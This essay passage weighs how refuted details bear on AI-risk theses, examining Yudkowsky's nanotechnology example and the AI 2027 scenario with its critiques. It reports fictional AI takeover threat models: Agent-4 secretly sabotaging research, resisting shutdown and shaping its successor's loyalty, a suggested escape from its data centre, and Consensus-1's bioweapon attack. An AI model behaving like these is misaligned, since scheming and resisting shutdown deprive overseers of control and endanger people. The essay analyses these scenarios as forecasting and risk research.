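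Refutations can have a shared cause too. So far, I have assumed that Bob is right each time. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that he is a pessimist who would reject any method of sinking a ship, whether or not it worked. After three refutations, the credence that MacGyver is capable is then about 22%, not 7%. After fifty, it is back up to about 43%. Even an incapable MacGyver has a 1 in 20 chance with each method, so a sound critic would probably have found at least one of the fifty that works, and fifty rejections suggest that Bob rejects everything. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) describe the same effect in archaeology, law and cryptography in *Too good to be true*. They find that a surprisingly small chance of a systemic failure makes high confidence very difficult to reach, and that evidence can become less convincing as it seems to get stronger.

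### What decides the size of the drop

The ten-examples argument relies on the ten being the clearest ways to sink the ship. If a writer searched carefully and published the best method they could find, its failure is evidence against the methods they ranked lower. It is much weaker evidence if they chose the method because it was vivid or easy to explain. Writers who fear AI might also be holding back their best examples. The reader who suggested engineered bacteria would not say which kind could be dangerous, calling that an "infohazard", or information that is harmful to spread. Someone replied that they knew a way to stop any engineered bacteria, but couldn't reveal it for the same reason.

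The joke is fair, because a secret example keeps the writer confident when the public ones fail but can't do much for readers who haven't seen it. A participant suggested that a sceptic with relevant expertise, whom both sides trust, could look at such arguments in private. The same participant worried that if few people see the arguments, the field will increasingly consist of people who were inclined to believe them.

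A refutation should lower confidence much more if it shows that something is physically impossible than if it shows only that people have found it hard. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the general rule that an observation strongly supports a hypothesis when it was probable under that hypothesis and improbable under the alternatives. Suppose you give a 50% chance to the claim that a superintelligence could build something like Yudkowsky's nanofactory. If it couldn't, human researchers would certainly have failed by now. But if it could, they would very likely have failed anyway, say with 90% probability. Learning that they failed should therefore lower your estimate only from 50% to about 47%. titotal mostly found difficulty rather than impossibility, so his findings justify a small drop in confidence in that claim, though they don't justify a high initial probability for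 it. They justify a larger drop in confidence that people are about to build nanofactories themselves.

A physical limit would constrain a superintelligence as much as it constrains us. *grey goo is unlikely* argues from such limits against the whole class of microscopic self-replicators that are superior to all biological life because they work in some fundamentally different way. For example, machines that melt their materials, as most 3D printers do, run into trouble because large temperature differences don't last at a small scale. Machines made largely of something rare would struggle to find more of it outside a controlled environment, and even algae and bacteria often run short of iron. If these arguments are right, a superintelligence would have to find a design that avoids the limits. They don't apply to a designed virus, which is biological.

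Physical arguments can also be wrong. One commenter under titotal's post estimated how long it would take to turn carbon dioxide from the air into diamond machines using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and got thousands of years for even 1% of the atmosphere. Someone else redid the calculation with the same figures and got about 30 years for all of the carbon dioxide. Another reader asked whether 1% was already far more than the machines would need to kill everything near the surface. So the limit was much weaker than it first seemed, and may not have constrained anything the scenario required.

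How much a failure should lower your confidence also depends on why you believed the thesis. If other arguments had already made you 99% sure that MacGyver was capable, then under the shared-cause model one failure lowers that to 98% and three lower it to 88%. You can therefore reasonably stay confident after the boiler story is refuted, provided the other arguments really do justify 99%. A reader whom the boiler story persuaded should go back to roughly what they thought before they heard it. The same refutation can therefore matter little to a writer but a great deal to some of the writer's readers. It isn't always clear, even to the person concerned, whether a belief came from the story or from other arguments. One of titotal's critics attributed Yudkowsky's interest in nanotechnology largely to what he read when he was "young and impressionable". If so, nanotechnology may have been a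 youthful enthusiasm that he later used as an illustration, or it may have helped to convince him that intelligence could achieve almost anything.

The failure is also evidence about Alice's judgement. Most passengers know as little about sandbars as they do about boilers, so they have to rely on her for both. If she was confident about the boilers ten times and wrong every time, they should trust her less about the sandbar. (The shared-cause model works here too, with "Alice understands ships" in place of "MacGyver is capable".) But this should only affect claims they were taking on trust, so a passenger who has seen the sandbar on a chart can be as sure of it as before.

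The same applies to Yudkowsky. His failed 1999 forecast of when nanotechnology would arrive is a reason to discount his estimates of how hard the technology is to develop. It is a weaker reason to discount his arguments about how training shapes an AI's goals, because readers can examine those arguments for themselves. A fair judgement of his record would also include the predictions he got right, such as his view that AI could solve protein folding.

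Alice can always say that she was wrong about the steel and right about the ship. Philosophers call the general problem the Duhem–Quine thesis. A prediction depends on auxiliary assumptions as well as on the core theory, so when it fails, one can always blame an auxiliary assumption. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) argues that probability helps by letting us compare whole theories, auxiliary assumptions included, by how likely they made what we observed. Additions made only to rescue a theory then count against it, because they lower the probability it gives to the observable world as a whole. Blaming the steel is reasonable if the steel was always the doubtful part. If Alice had warned about the sandbar before Bob spoke, the sandbar counts as a separate reason. If she thought of it only afterwards, her listeners should ask what probability they would have given it that morning. On this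 test, the defenders of Yudkowsky's thesis do fairly well, because some of them described nanotechnology as one option among many about ten years before titotal's post.

### Whether a sound detail should raise confidence

If a refuted detail can't count against a thesis, then a plausible detail can't count in favour of it. This follows from a simple identity. Write T for the thesis and D for the claim that the detail holds up:

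P(T) = P(D) × P(T given D) + P(not D) × P(T given not D)

Your present credence in the thesis is an average of what it would be if the detail held up and what it would be if it didn't, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if one outcome would lower your credence, the other must raise it, and if one would leave it unchanged, so would the other. *Falsifiability of Isolated Spacetime Regions* (2019), a physics paper, proves the extreme case, in which one result of an experiment would rule out a hypothesis. The other result must then increase confidence in the hypothesis, unless that result was already certain.

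The parodist can consistently refuse to update on Bob's reply only if they would have been equally unmoved had Bob inspected the boilers and said that MacGyver could easily blow them up. Probably few people would be. The imaginary world without examples is a good argument for the same reason, since people who admit that they would be less worried in that world have admitted that the examples count as evidence.

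If confirming a detail would raise confidence in the thesis, refuting it should lower that confidence, but not necessarily by the same amount. In the shared-cause model, refuting the boilers lowers the credence that MacGyver is capable from 50% to 30%, while confirming that he could explode them would have raised it to 92%. Confirmation moves the credence about twice as far because it was about half as likely as refutation. So a writer can fairly gain much more from an example that works than they would lose from one that doesn't, if everybody knew the example was unlikely to work.

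A claim that something is possible is the extreme case of this. One sound method proves that MacGyver can sink the ship, but one failed method doesn't prove that he can't. In the independent model, a success raises the 83% to 100% and a failure lowers it to 76%. A claim about *every* case works the other way round. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) points out that a single failure reduces the probability that something always succeeds to zero, but hardly affects an estimate of how often it succeeds. If you start by treating all success rates as equally likely and then see 99 successes and one failure, the chance of success next time is 100/102, or about 98%. With 100 successes, it would have been 99%. "Nearly every pathway ends in ruin" is a claim about a rate, so a single story hardly affects it either way.

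A merely plausible detail is also much weaker evidence than a sound one. An imaginative writer can think of a plausible way to sink nearly any ship, so hearing one should make you only slightly more confident that the ship is in danger. A detail that sounds right should be weighed against one that sounds wrong, and a proof that a detail works against a proof that it fails. People on both sides apply double standards here. Some writers let a vivid scene persuade readers but demand that critics prove it impossible, and some critics demand a working blueprint but count a few failed experiments as a refutation.

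Yudkowsky presented nanotechnology as a lower bound that was enough to support his point, so he evidently meant it to raise readers' confidence in the thesis. Readers whose confidence rose because of it should lower it again to the extent that they now doubt the example, whether or not he still uses it. Readers who always thought the example was only illustrative, and gave it no weight, don't need to lower their confidence when they doubt it.

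## AI 2027: which parts carry the weight

*AI 2027* is much harder to separate from its details than the Sable story. The scenario, published in April 2025 by the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, describes how AI companies reach superintelligence by the end of 2027 and how, in one of two endings, an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Alexander is the blogger who complained about parallel scaling in the Sable story.

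Yudkowsky and Soares say that their story isn't a prediction. *AI 2027* calls its story a "best guess" and gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal, so its authors can't so easily answer a critic by saying that a detail was only an illustration. But a late note in *AI 2027* says that they are "not particularly attached to this particular scenario". These statements are compatible if they would defend some parts of the story and not others, and since publication they have said a fair amount about which parts they would defend.

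### The story

The story begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, focuses on building AIs that help with AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would with human researchers alone. China has far less computing power, and early in 2027 its spies steal the files of OpenBrain's best model. At about the same time, AIs take over nearly all the company's coding. From then on, each generation of AI does more of the work of building the next.

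By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which acquired its own goals in training. Roughly, these are to keep doing AI research, keep gaining knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. Agent-4 secretly sabotages research that might expose it and plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Researchers find suspicious signs but no proof, and someone leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee of company and government officials then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while the leading Chinese project is only two months behind.

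In the "race" ending, the company carries on with Agent-4, which builds Agent-5. Agent-5 wins the trust of the company and then of the government, and robots build factories that make more robots. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange a treaty under which a single AI called Consensus-1 will supposedly serve both countries. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

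In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI. It has only a few months to test the new system, but the system turns out to be aligned. The authors wrote the race ending first because they considered it the most plausible continuation, and they say the slowdown isn't a recommendation. Lifland says they spent a while trying to write a good ending in which humanity had more than a few months to solve the problem, but they could not make the politics realistic.

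Expandable notes in the text explain points such as how training could have produced Agent-4's goals. In one note, the authors warn that the forecast is much better grounded through 2026 than afterwards, because they could mostly extend existing trends until AI began to speed up AI research. They thought the progress shown in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. The website has five research supplements, on timelines (when AIs will be able to do all the coding), takeoff (how fast progress goes after that), computing power, AI goals, and security.

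### Five theses

At least five general claims lie behind the plot:

- **The date.** AI that surpasses people at all mental work could arrive in about 2027.
- **The speed-up.** Once AIs can do AI research, superintelligence follows within a year or so.
- **Misaligned goals.** The AIs end up with goals that their makers did not intend, and the makers fail to correct them.
- **Takeover.** An AI with such goals could gain control of the world.
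- **The race.** Rivalry between the United States and China keeps either from stopping in time.

These claims need different evidence, and the authors held them with different degrees of confidence. In episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland explained that the team tried to depict what they thought was most likely on timelines, misalignment and government involvement. They then filled in many details that they knew were individually unlikely. Lifland said the sequence of safety techniques that OpenBrain tries mattered as an "existence proof" of something plausible, but that the team had no confidence in those specific events.

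Agent-4's specific goals are an example of illustrative detail. Lifland thought the team had given that hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, though he wasn't sure of the figure. A different unintended goal would support the thesis about misalignment just as well, but the takeover requires a goal that power would help the AI achieve. An AI that only flattered its users would also be misaligned, but it would have no reason to take over.

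The bioweapon is even easier to replace. By 2030 Consensus-1 runs the economy and the armed forces, and Lifland said the outcome was "overdetermined" once everybody was deferring to misaligned AIs. He put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, since keeping them alive would take very little of its resources, and said many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. So its authors thought the most memorable event in AI 2027 might well not happen even if all five theses were true. They were confident that humanity would have lost control by the end of 2027 in that story, more than two years before anyone dies.

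### What the supplements supported

Readers of a story with five technical appendices will probably assume that the research came first and that the story dramatizes its results. That assumption came into dispute in mid-2025, after titotal, the physicist who had investigated diamondoid bacteria, published a long critique of the timelines supplement.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation that designed the AI 2027 website, thought that critics had misunderstood what the supplements were for. In his view, people who forecast something this complicated have a mental picture that covers far more than any formal model could. They write a scenario that fits the picture, then use simple models to check that the scenario doesn't contradict known trends. He doubted that anyone on the team believed anything because of the curve-fitting, and wondered whether the project would have been better without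 the supplements. Someone replied that most people they had talked to outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear this.

Kokotajlo thought Habryka had understated the supplements' role. After comparing memories with Lifland, he described how each supplement had contributed. The team had worked on the story and the research in parallel for months, writing and editing both.

The story uses Dean's forecasts of computing power directly. The first version dates from early 2024. Such numbers are easy to update because changing them rarely affects the plot. Early drafts of the supplement on goals led the team to choose the goals the AIs end up with. The security forecast confirmed that China could probably steal a model, and helped settle some details about cyberattacks. The takeoff forecast shaped which milestones appear and how much the AIs at each stage speed up research, although Kokotajlo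 couldn't remember whether it had changed how quickly one milestone follows another.

The timelines model had the least influence on the plot. The team chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median when they started. He had based that median on a crude early version of the model and on his thinking about how much AIs would gain from more training on long tasks. The finished model served mainly as a check, and Kokotajlo said they would have rewritten the story if it had made 2027 look implausible.

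The supplement that critics examined most closely had contributed little to the scenario. Lifland estimated that it took about 5% as much effort as the story, and he was surprised that so much of the good criticism was about it. Nobody on the team seems to have asked which part a sceptical outsider would check first. The supplement was a model with published code and numbers, which made it much easier to check than a story, and it appeared to justify the year in the title.

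How the authors came to believe something is separate from what supports it. Even if Kokotajlo had guessed 2027 casually, a good model could still have shown that the guess was reasonable. A check supports a belief if it could have gone against the belief and didn't. titotal's critique matters mostly because it suggests that this check could hardly have gone against the guess.

### The curve that reaches infinity

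One of the supplement's two methods starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long tasks take skilled people and how often AIs succeed at them. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. These horizons have been doubling every few months, so a forecaster can extend the trend to the point where an AI could do all the coding in AI research.

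The authors gave roughly equal weight to two ways of extending it. On the ordinary exponential curve every doubling takes the same time. On the other, which they called superexponential, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The starting horizon was 15 minutes and the first doubling took 4.5 months, so the time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

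This can't exceed 45 months, however large n is. The horizon becomes infinite at that point, so an AI on this curve will reach any target within four years, whatever its starting horizon.

Lifland, for example, thought that a superhuman coder needed a time horizon of ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes. Those doublings would take about 73 months on the exponential curve and about 37 on the superexponential one. If the starting horizon had been 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, the exponential curve would need almost 20 years to reach the target, but the superexponential curve would need just under 45 months, only about eight more. A Reddit user tried this starting point in the authors' code, which also allows for uncertainty and for AI speeding up research. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although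 the median was 2035.

titotal concluded that the choice of curve was doing most of the work, with very little evidence behind it. "Superexponential" describes any curve that rises faster than an exponential, and there are infinitely many of those. The original model also treated the 10% as certain. With a free choice of curve and several adjustable numbers, he argued, one could produce a trend to suit almost any story.

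Lifland expects a curve of this kind because he thinks AIs will eventually be better than people at tasks of every length. Their horizon will then be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. He also thinks that an AI able to do a hundred-year project would need few new skills to do a five-hundred-year one. Both arguments are reasonable, but they give little basis for estimating when the horizon becomes infinite. Lifland accepted that the particular curve was fairly arbitrary, and told AXRP that the difficulty of choosing its shape was one of the method's biggest limitations.

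Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland thanked titotal and paid him $500 for finding mistakes. They dropped one of their arguments for the faster curve and admitted that a graph they had posted on Twitter didn't represent the model's typical output. But they stood by their core conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. An updated version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave about a 25–40% chance of such coders arriving by the end of 2027. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but was sure that the trend had no built-in acceleration would still get more than 10%. Lifland later added that the corrections might move the team's median significantly.

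"A serious possibility" is a modest claim, and titotal's critique doesn't refute it. He was not offering a rival date. He showed that a large part of the model expressed the authors' intuitions in the form of a calculation, which Lifland partly accepted. One reader explained why this mattered. It is some evidence for a date if capable people with a good record find it plausible and can draw a curve that agrees with them. It would be a different and better kind of evidence if existing trends led there without adjustment. Readers who thought they had the better kind should have become less confident in the date, while those who were relying on Kokotajlo's judgement all along had little reason to change their minds. (He does have a record to rely on. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that correctly anticipated training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports.)

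Work on the model helped move Kokotajlo's own median forecast from 2027 to 2028, but the story was nearly finished by then.

### The most likely year and the median

When AI 2027 appeared, none of its authors thought superhuman AI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI (AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do) was 2028, and Lifland's was about 2031. They regarded 2027 as the most likely single year, or close to it.

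The most likely year (the mode) can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 16% to 2027, 13% to 2028 and 11% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is a 74% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2027. Technology forecasts often look like this, because a project can finish only a little early but can be very late.

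Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, explains in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the scenario's date is also early because its writers asked at each step what would most plausibly happen next. People who plan building work this way usually finish late, because at least one surprise is likely even when each is unlikely. Harms's examples of surprises include wars, tariffs on chips and the arrest of an important chief executive. Some surprises would speed things up, but he thinks the delays could be much larger. Lifland made a similar point on AXRP. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely event will never include it, even though it has a better than 60% chance of happening at least once between April 2025 and the end of 2027. He thought the scenario should probably have included more strange events, though these would also have given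 critics more to attack.

The authors considered moving the story back a year when Kokotajlo's median changed, but decided against it because it would have been a lot of work and, in his view, would not have changed any of the implications. They noted the difference in the first footnote, and he didn't expect people to make much of it.

People made a great deal of the 2027 date. Lifland thinks the scenario's name contributed to this, and it almost certainly did. The date was also the newest part. A commenter on titotal's critique pointed out that people in the field had discussed similar takeoff speeds for years, and some much faster ones, so the aggressive timeline was what made AI 2027 news. In November 2025 the authors added a note near the top of the page saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. A footnote had said this from the start, so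 they were not retreating from a bolder claim, but readers who saw only the title had good reason to think they were. Harms had predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and wished the authors had made their longer medians more visible.

Marcus thinks AI 2027 relies on narrative techniques rather than forecasting, and he calls it a work of fiction, not science. This at least partly explains how it persuaded people. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland considers him a very large contributor to the project's success. But good writing does not show that a thesis is poorly supported. Marcus mostly approves of trying to stir people into action, though he worries that frightening them could harm the cause of AI safety.

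### How the date has fared

The scenario's decisive months are still to come, so nobody can yet say the date was wrong. Its early forecasts were somewhat too fast. The authors predicted in footnotes that agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. One of the scenario's defenders found that the best scores by that summer were about 60% and 75%.

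AI 2027 places superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after the scenario was published. Its authors later judged that AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they revised to "more like 75%". If progress continued at the lower rate, superintelligence would take 49 months and arrive in spring 2029. At the higher rate, it would take 43 months and arrive in late 2028. These dates are only a rough guide, because most of the progress in the scenario comes from AIs speeding up research during 2027, and slow progress in 2025 is weak evidence of how strong that effect will be.

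In his AXRP interview, recorded early in 2026, Lifland said that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to about 2030, as of the team's last official update. He noted that this update came before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and reports of impressive revenue growth from Anthropic's coding product. The team's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026), put the doubling time of AI time horizons at between 4 and 4.5 months. The original model started from 4.5 months, so that number has held up well. Whether the doublings will keep getting shorter is still in dispute.

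In the team's newer model, Lifland gives about a 90% chance to some form of superexponential growth, up from 45%, but with a wide range for how strong the effect is. The new model also measures progress relative to the computing power and better algorithms that go into AI, instead of over time. Investment can't keep growing as fast as it has, so if AI doesn't automate research in the next few years, he expects the trend to slow.

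### Many wrong details and the same danger

Critics of the other theses disagree with AI 2027 in very different ways. Harms disagrees with something in almost every month of its account of 2027. He expects events to happen slightly more slowly and several American companies to stay nearly level. He thinks China would rather follow closely than expose its spies by stealing a model, and he doubts that an American president would take misalignment seriously. He also thinks Agent-4 would try to escape from its data centre, partly because it will have read AI 2027 and will know that a committee might shut it down. He doesn't think the AI would need a bioweapon once it was in control.

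Harms calls most of his disagreements "quibbles" and says that none of them changes the big picture, that we are on a path that will probably lead to catastrophe. This is useful evidence that the details are replaceable. Somebody can reject the theft, the single leading company and the plague, and still tell a story in which humanity loses control at about the same time. But Harms already expected catastrophe for other reasons, so he would find that changing the details makes no difference. A reader whose fear of AI came from this scenario would have to check separately whether each change affects the conclusion.

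His change to the size of OpenBrain's lead matters more than he acknowledges. In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, so one misaligned AI can gain the trust of a whole government. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose this lead in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead. They began to doubt it before publication but kept it because changing it would have affected everything that followed. They now think a close race is more likely. Lifland said they should have been able to predict this if they had guessed that computing power would not be concentrated in one company.

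If several companies had equally good AIs, a misaligned one would have rivals that might expose it, and a government could compare their advice. Lifland thinks one company might still come to dominate, since a two-month lead matters a lot when progress is extremely fast, and a government may prefer to rely on one company. He thinks the AIs could probably cooperate if all of them were misaligned, but he isn't sure. The single leading company began as a convenient simplification, but the takeover thesis loses some support without it.

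### If defenders have AI too

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, builds his whole case on a similar point in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He sets aside the date and the question of whether superintelligent AI is dangerous by default. He objects that the leading AI in the story gains godlike powers to attack while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. Yet the scenario's own charts show people having cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, even in the race ending.

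Buterin begins with the bioweapon. He estimates that better air filtering and ultraviolet lamps could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by 3, and modest improvements to the immune system by 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18, so a disease that each infected person would have passed to 15 others would instead pass to fewer than one on average, and would die out. Constant genetic monitoring of the air would also make it hard for a new virus to spread undetected. Buterin agrees that nobody could install all of this quickly in today's world. But if the world's strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he thinks the second-strongest should be able to put filters and sensors in our buildings.

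He doesn't claim that people would win a war like this comfortably. An AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it. He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write software without serious security flaws, he says, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as AI 2027 describes. And people facing a superhuman persuader could use a slightly weaker AI of their own to analyse what it tells them.

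Kokotajlo reposted the essay the next day as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and readers there and elsewhere debated it at length. One reader objected that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to the same coalition, so people would get their filters, vaccines and loyal advisers from the AIs they needed protection from. Those AIs could supply faulty ones or none.

This reply is strong in the world of the race ending, and Buterin partly anticipates it. He writes that his defences work only if Consensus-1 doesn't control all the local authorities in charge of physical security, can't hack the rest, and doesn't dominate what people read. None of these conditions holds in AI 2027, because by 2030 everyone has already handed over control. So if one accepts how the AI got into that position, his objection to the bioweapon doesn't weaken the takeover thesis. His stronger argument is that the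 AI need not reach that position, and that people still have time to make the choices that determine whether one AI can easily dispose of everybody else. If he is right, the takeover thesis fails as a general claim, though it could still come true in a world that let one AI get far ahead.

Some of the policy conclusions would also change. Someone who thinks the leading AI will win regardless will want to make sure it is benevolent, and may want a responsible company to build it first. Buterin thinks this is dangerous because it removes the rivals that could restrain the leader if its alignment failed. He still favours slowing down, since every extra year gives people more time to build defences.

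### If coding isn't the bottleneck

The blogger SE Gyges thinks nearly every important detail of AI 2027 is wrong, and objects that the scenario requires many separate things to happen as its authors expect. That objection is correct about the full story, and the authors would agree. It is weaker against the five theses, since each can be true without the others. The more damaging criticisms are about particular claims, and the most important is about the speed-up.

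In the story, AI that writes excellent code makes research several times faster. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a multiplier. OpenBrain's is 1.5 in early 2026, so in one week it improves its algorithms as much as it would have in a week and a half without AI. By January 2027 the multiplier is 3. A multiplier can't produce endless progress, because discoveries get harder to make. If human researchers would have used up the available improvements in five to ten years, AIs with a multiplier of 100 would use them up in about 18 to 37 days. AI 2027's thesis is that enough improvements remain for this process to reach superintelligence.

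Gyges doubts that the speedup in AI research would get properly started. He thinks coding assistants have so far produced only marginal, hard-to-measure gains, and that nobody knows how much a better one would add to research. AI 2027 says superhuman coders would let researchers try many more ideas and would stop failed experiments promptly. Gyges answers that a researcher can already stop a failed experiment with a single line of code and queue as many others as the computers have room for. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for computers, faster programmers won't help much.

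The takeoff supplement allows for this, since the multiplier includes the time experiments take. But nobody has observed the feedback loop at the strength the story requires, and Lifland is very uncertain about it. The story puts less than a year between fully automated coding and superintelligence, while Lifland told AXRP that his median for that gap was two years, with a 20% chance of ten years or more.

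In *AGI probably not 2027*, a discussion of Gyges's essay, a participant who is evidently Kokotajlo writes that he disagrees with most of the critiques and asks the critics for alternative scenarios, so that people can compare one scenario with another. Gyges would probably decline, because he doubts that anyone can predict when research will produce results, and an alternative scenario would rely on the same kind of prediction.

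If Gyges is right about research, AI 2027 loses more than its speed-up, because humanity's defeat in the scenario depends largely on years of progress happening in months. Researchers get only weeks to work out whether Agent-4 is plotting, a two-month Chinese lag looks like an emergency, and the company lets AIs supervise other AIs because people can't keep up. If the same progress took ten years, people would have time to investigate the suspicious signs and try again. They might still fail, because Agent-4's goals come from the way OpenBrain trains it, and that training could go just as wrong at a slower pace.

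### The race between states

Gyges also objects to how the story treats China. In the slowdown ending, the American AI is aligned and the Chinese one isn't, so making AI safe and making sure America wins are the same goal. He thinks readers will take AI 2027 as a warning about competition with China, whatever the authors intended. He points to an interview in which Vice President JD Vance, who had read it, said he didn't know whether America could pause, because China might not. Someone replied that it was remarkable that a single piece of writing had got a vice president to discuss a pause at all.

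The authors have since shown that they don't regard the race as inevitable. In 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe as what the team thinks should happen instead. In that scenario, the United States and China make a verified agreement to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment. The race thesis is therefore a forecast of what governments will do if nobody changes their incentives. The authors would most like to see it proved false by an agreement like this one.

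The five theses, with the main evidence and criticism for each, look like this:

| Thesis | What supports it | What critics have challenged | What would remain if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date | Time-horizon trends; Kokotajlo's judgement and record | titotal: the choice of curve does most of the work; early forecasts were too fast | The other four, at a later date and with more time to prepare |
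| The speed-up | The takeoff supplement; the feedback loop between AI and AI research | Gyges: better coding may add little to research | Misaligned goals, and perhaps a slow takeover with more chances to stop it |
| Misaligned goals | The goals supplement; early signs in present systems; the team's own median view | The authors themselves call this one of the hardest parts to predict | The danger that whoever controls the AI gains too much power |
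| Takeover | War games; the account of how a trusted AI gains influence | Buterin: defenders would have AI too; a close race is more likely than one leader | AIs that do serious damage but can't win |
| The race | China's position; the theft of a model; war games | Harms: China may be content to follow; the authors' own *AI 2040* shows another course | Competition between companies, and all the technical problems |

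The row on goals has the weakest support, and it has attracted much less attention than the date. Lifland told AXRP that the team had no alignment forecast comparable to those for timelines and takeoff. They worked out at a whiteboard what the AI would want at each stage. When he tried to explain why they had decided it would be misaligned, he said it was probably just the team's median view going in. The supplement on goals is more useful than the timelines model for testing whether AI is dangerous, rather than whether it is coming soon.

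The rows also affect one another. Lifland thinks that the date and the speed-up are strongly correlated. If AIs automate coding soon, it will have taken relatively little computing power and few new ideas, and the remaining steps will probably need little of either too. By the same reasoning, every year without this automation is some evidence for a slower takeoff. A slower takeoff in turn favours Buterin, who says that his arguments become stronger the longer the timelines are. Harms recalls that Kokotajlo is much less pessimistic about superintelligence if it comes after 2030. Kokotajlo was therefore right that he could have set the story a year later without changing its implications, but setting it fifteen years later would have changed them.

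## Tests for finding which claims carry the argument

Readers know which parts of *AI 2027* its authors would defend largely because Lifland told an interviewer, most of a year after publication. Most writers never give an interview like that, and even a frank writer can be wrong about their own argument. Readers can test which claims an argument depends on by removing a detail, replacing it with an alternative, varying it by degrees, or comparing the scenario with others. These tests all require a stated thesis and can give the wrong answer.

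Philosophers of science have worked on a similar problem for decades. Physicists sometimes argue for a conclusion about the real world by telling a short imaginary story, called a *thought experiment*, and philosophers disagree about how much of the story the conclusion needs.

### Removal

The philosopher John Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. They include particulars that are irrelevant to the generality of the conclusion, so a plain argument could replace the story and prove just as much, although it might be harder to follow.

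One of his examples is a rotating disc that Einstein imagined in about 1912, while he was working towards general relativity. According to special relativity, a moving object shrinks along its direction of motion. If you measure the spinning disc with short rods, the rods along a radius move sideways and keep their length, but the rods along the rim move lengthwise and shrink. You therefore need more rods to go round the rim than you would if the disc were still. Norton turns this into four premises and two conclusions, roughly as follows:

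1. In Euclidean geometry, the measured circumference of a disc is π times its diameter.
2. The geometry of a disc that isn't rotating is Euclidean.
3. On a rotating disc, lengths along the radius stay the same.
4. On a rotating disc, lengths along the rim contract.
5. So the measured circumference of a rotating disc is more than π times its measured diameter.
6. So the geometry of a rotating disc is not Euclidean.

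The disc's size and colour are no longer in the argument because the conclusion doesn't need them. Premise 4 has to stay, since line 5 doesn't follow without it.

To run the removal test on a scenario, you need its thesis and a numbered argument for it. You delete one claim from the argument and judge how well the rest supports the thesis. If the support is as good as before, the claim was illustrative, and if it is gone or much weaker, the claim was load-bearing. Deleting the claim from the plot doesn't test this. The Sable story stops without the cancer virus, for example, but the argument may not depend on the virus.

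The test fails if the argument relies on a premise that nobody has written down. *On Thought Experiments* (Norton, 2004) gives an example. A rod cut from a metal plate leaves a slot of exactly its own size, then glides towards the slot at an angle. From the plate's point of view, the moving rod has shrunk, so it passes through easily. From the rod's point of view, the slot is moving and has shrunk, so the rod shouldn't fit. The contradiction comes from assuming that the rod and slot are parallel from both points of view. From the rod's, they are tilted relative to each other, which lets a longer rod through a shorter slot. The assumption is so natural that people don't notice making it, and they may wrongly conclude that moving objects don't really shrink.

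Critics can easily miss a scenario's unstated assumptions. The bioweapon is the most vivid detail in *AI 2027*, but Buterin's best objection was to the background assumption that everyone else's defences are weak. A reader who tested the argument by deleting its stated claims one by one would not have found that assumption.

In *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment*, Tamar Gendler (1998) argues that stripping a thought experiment down to an argument can also weaken the case for its conclusion. She thinks people who reason about particular objects in an imaginary scene can justify a conclusion that a straightforward argument from the same information could not. Her example is the story with which Galileo reputedly refuted the Aristotelian theory that heavier bodies fall faster. On this theory, if a light stone is tied to a heavy one, the light stone should hold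 the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster.

Norton accepts that finding a contradiction doesn't settle which belief to give up. But he doubts that a vivid scene is a better guide, because the scene with the rod and the slot leads people almost irresistibly to give up the wrong one.

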